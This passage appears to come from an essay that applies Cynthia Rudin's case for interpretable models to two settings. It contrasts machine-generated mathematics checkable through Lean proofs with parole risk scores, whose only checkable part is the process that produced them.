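Rudin wants people to use models whose calculations they can follow. Nobody can follow the calculation that produced the 722 manuscripts, but checking the results that have Lean proofs doesn't require it. If a mathematician has confirmed that the formal statement is the right one, an inherently interpretable model could not make the theorem any more certain. Rudin also says that a black box with an explanation leaves people with two models to troubleshoot. That doesn't apply here, because the proof doesn't describe the model and can be checked without it.

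This is an exception to Rudin's emphasis on process, and it applies to any task where a black box can supply something that people or simple programs can check. But her argument is about high-stakes decisions, and her main examples, predictions about people, don't come with anything similar to check.

Suppose a parole board sees a score that gives a man a 70% chance of arrest within two years. No document could prove that figure the way a path proves that a maze has an exit. Waiting won't settle it either. If he isn't arrested, the score may still have been reasonable, since it implies that 30 of every 100 people who receive it won't be arrested. Fok and Weld make the same point about reoffending, which depends partly on things nobody can know when the board decides.

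At the hearing, people can check only how the score was produced: whether the inputs are correct, the arithmetic is right, and the rule makes sense. A short published formula lets them do this.

Fok and Weld's theory suggests that a published formula wouldn't have helped the board much in judging whether Rodríguez would commit another crime. But the formula would have let him prove, in a few lines of arithmetic, what his score should have been.
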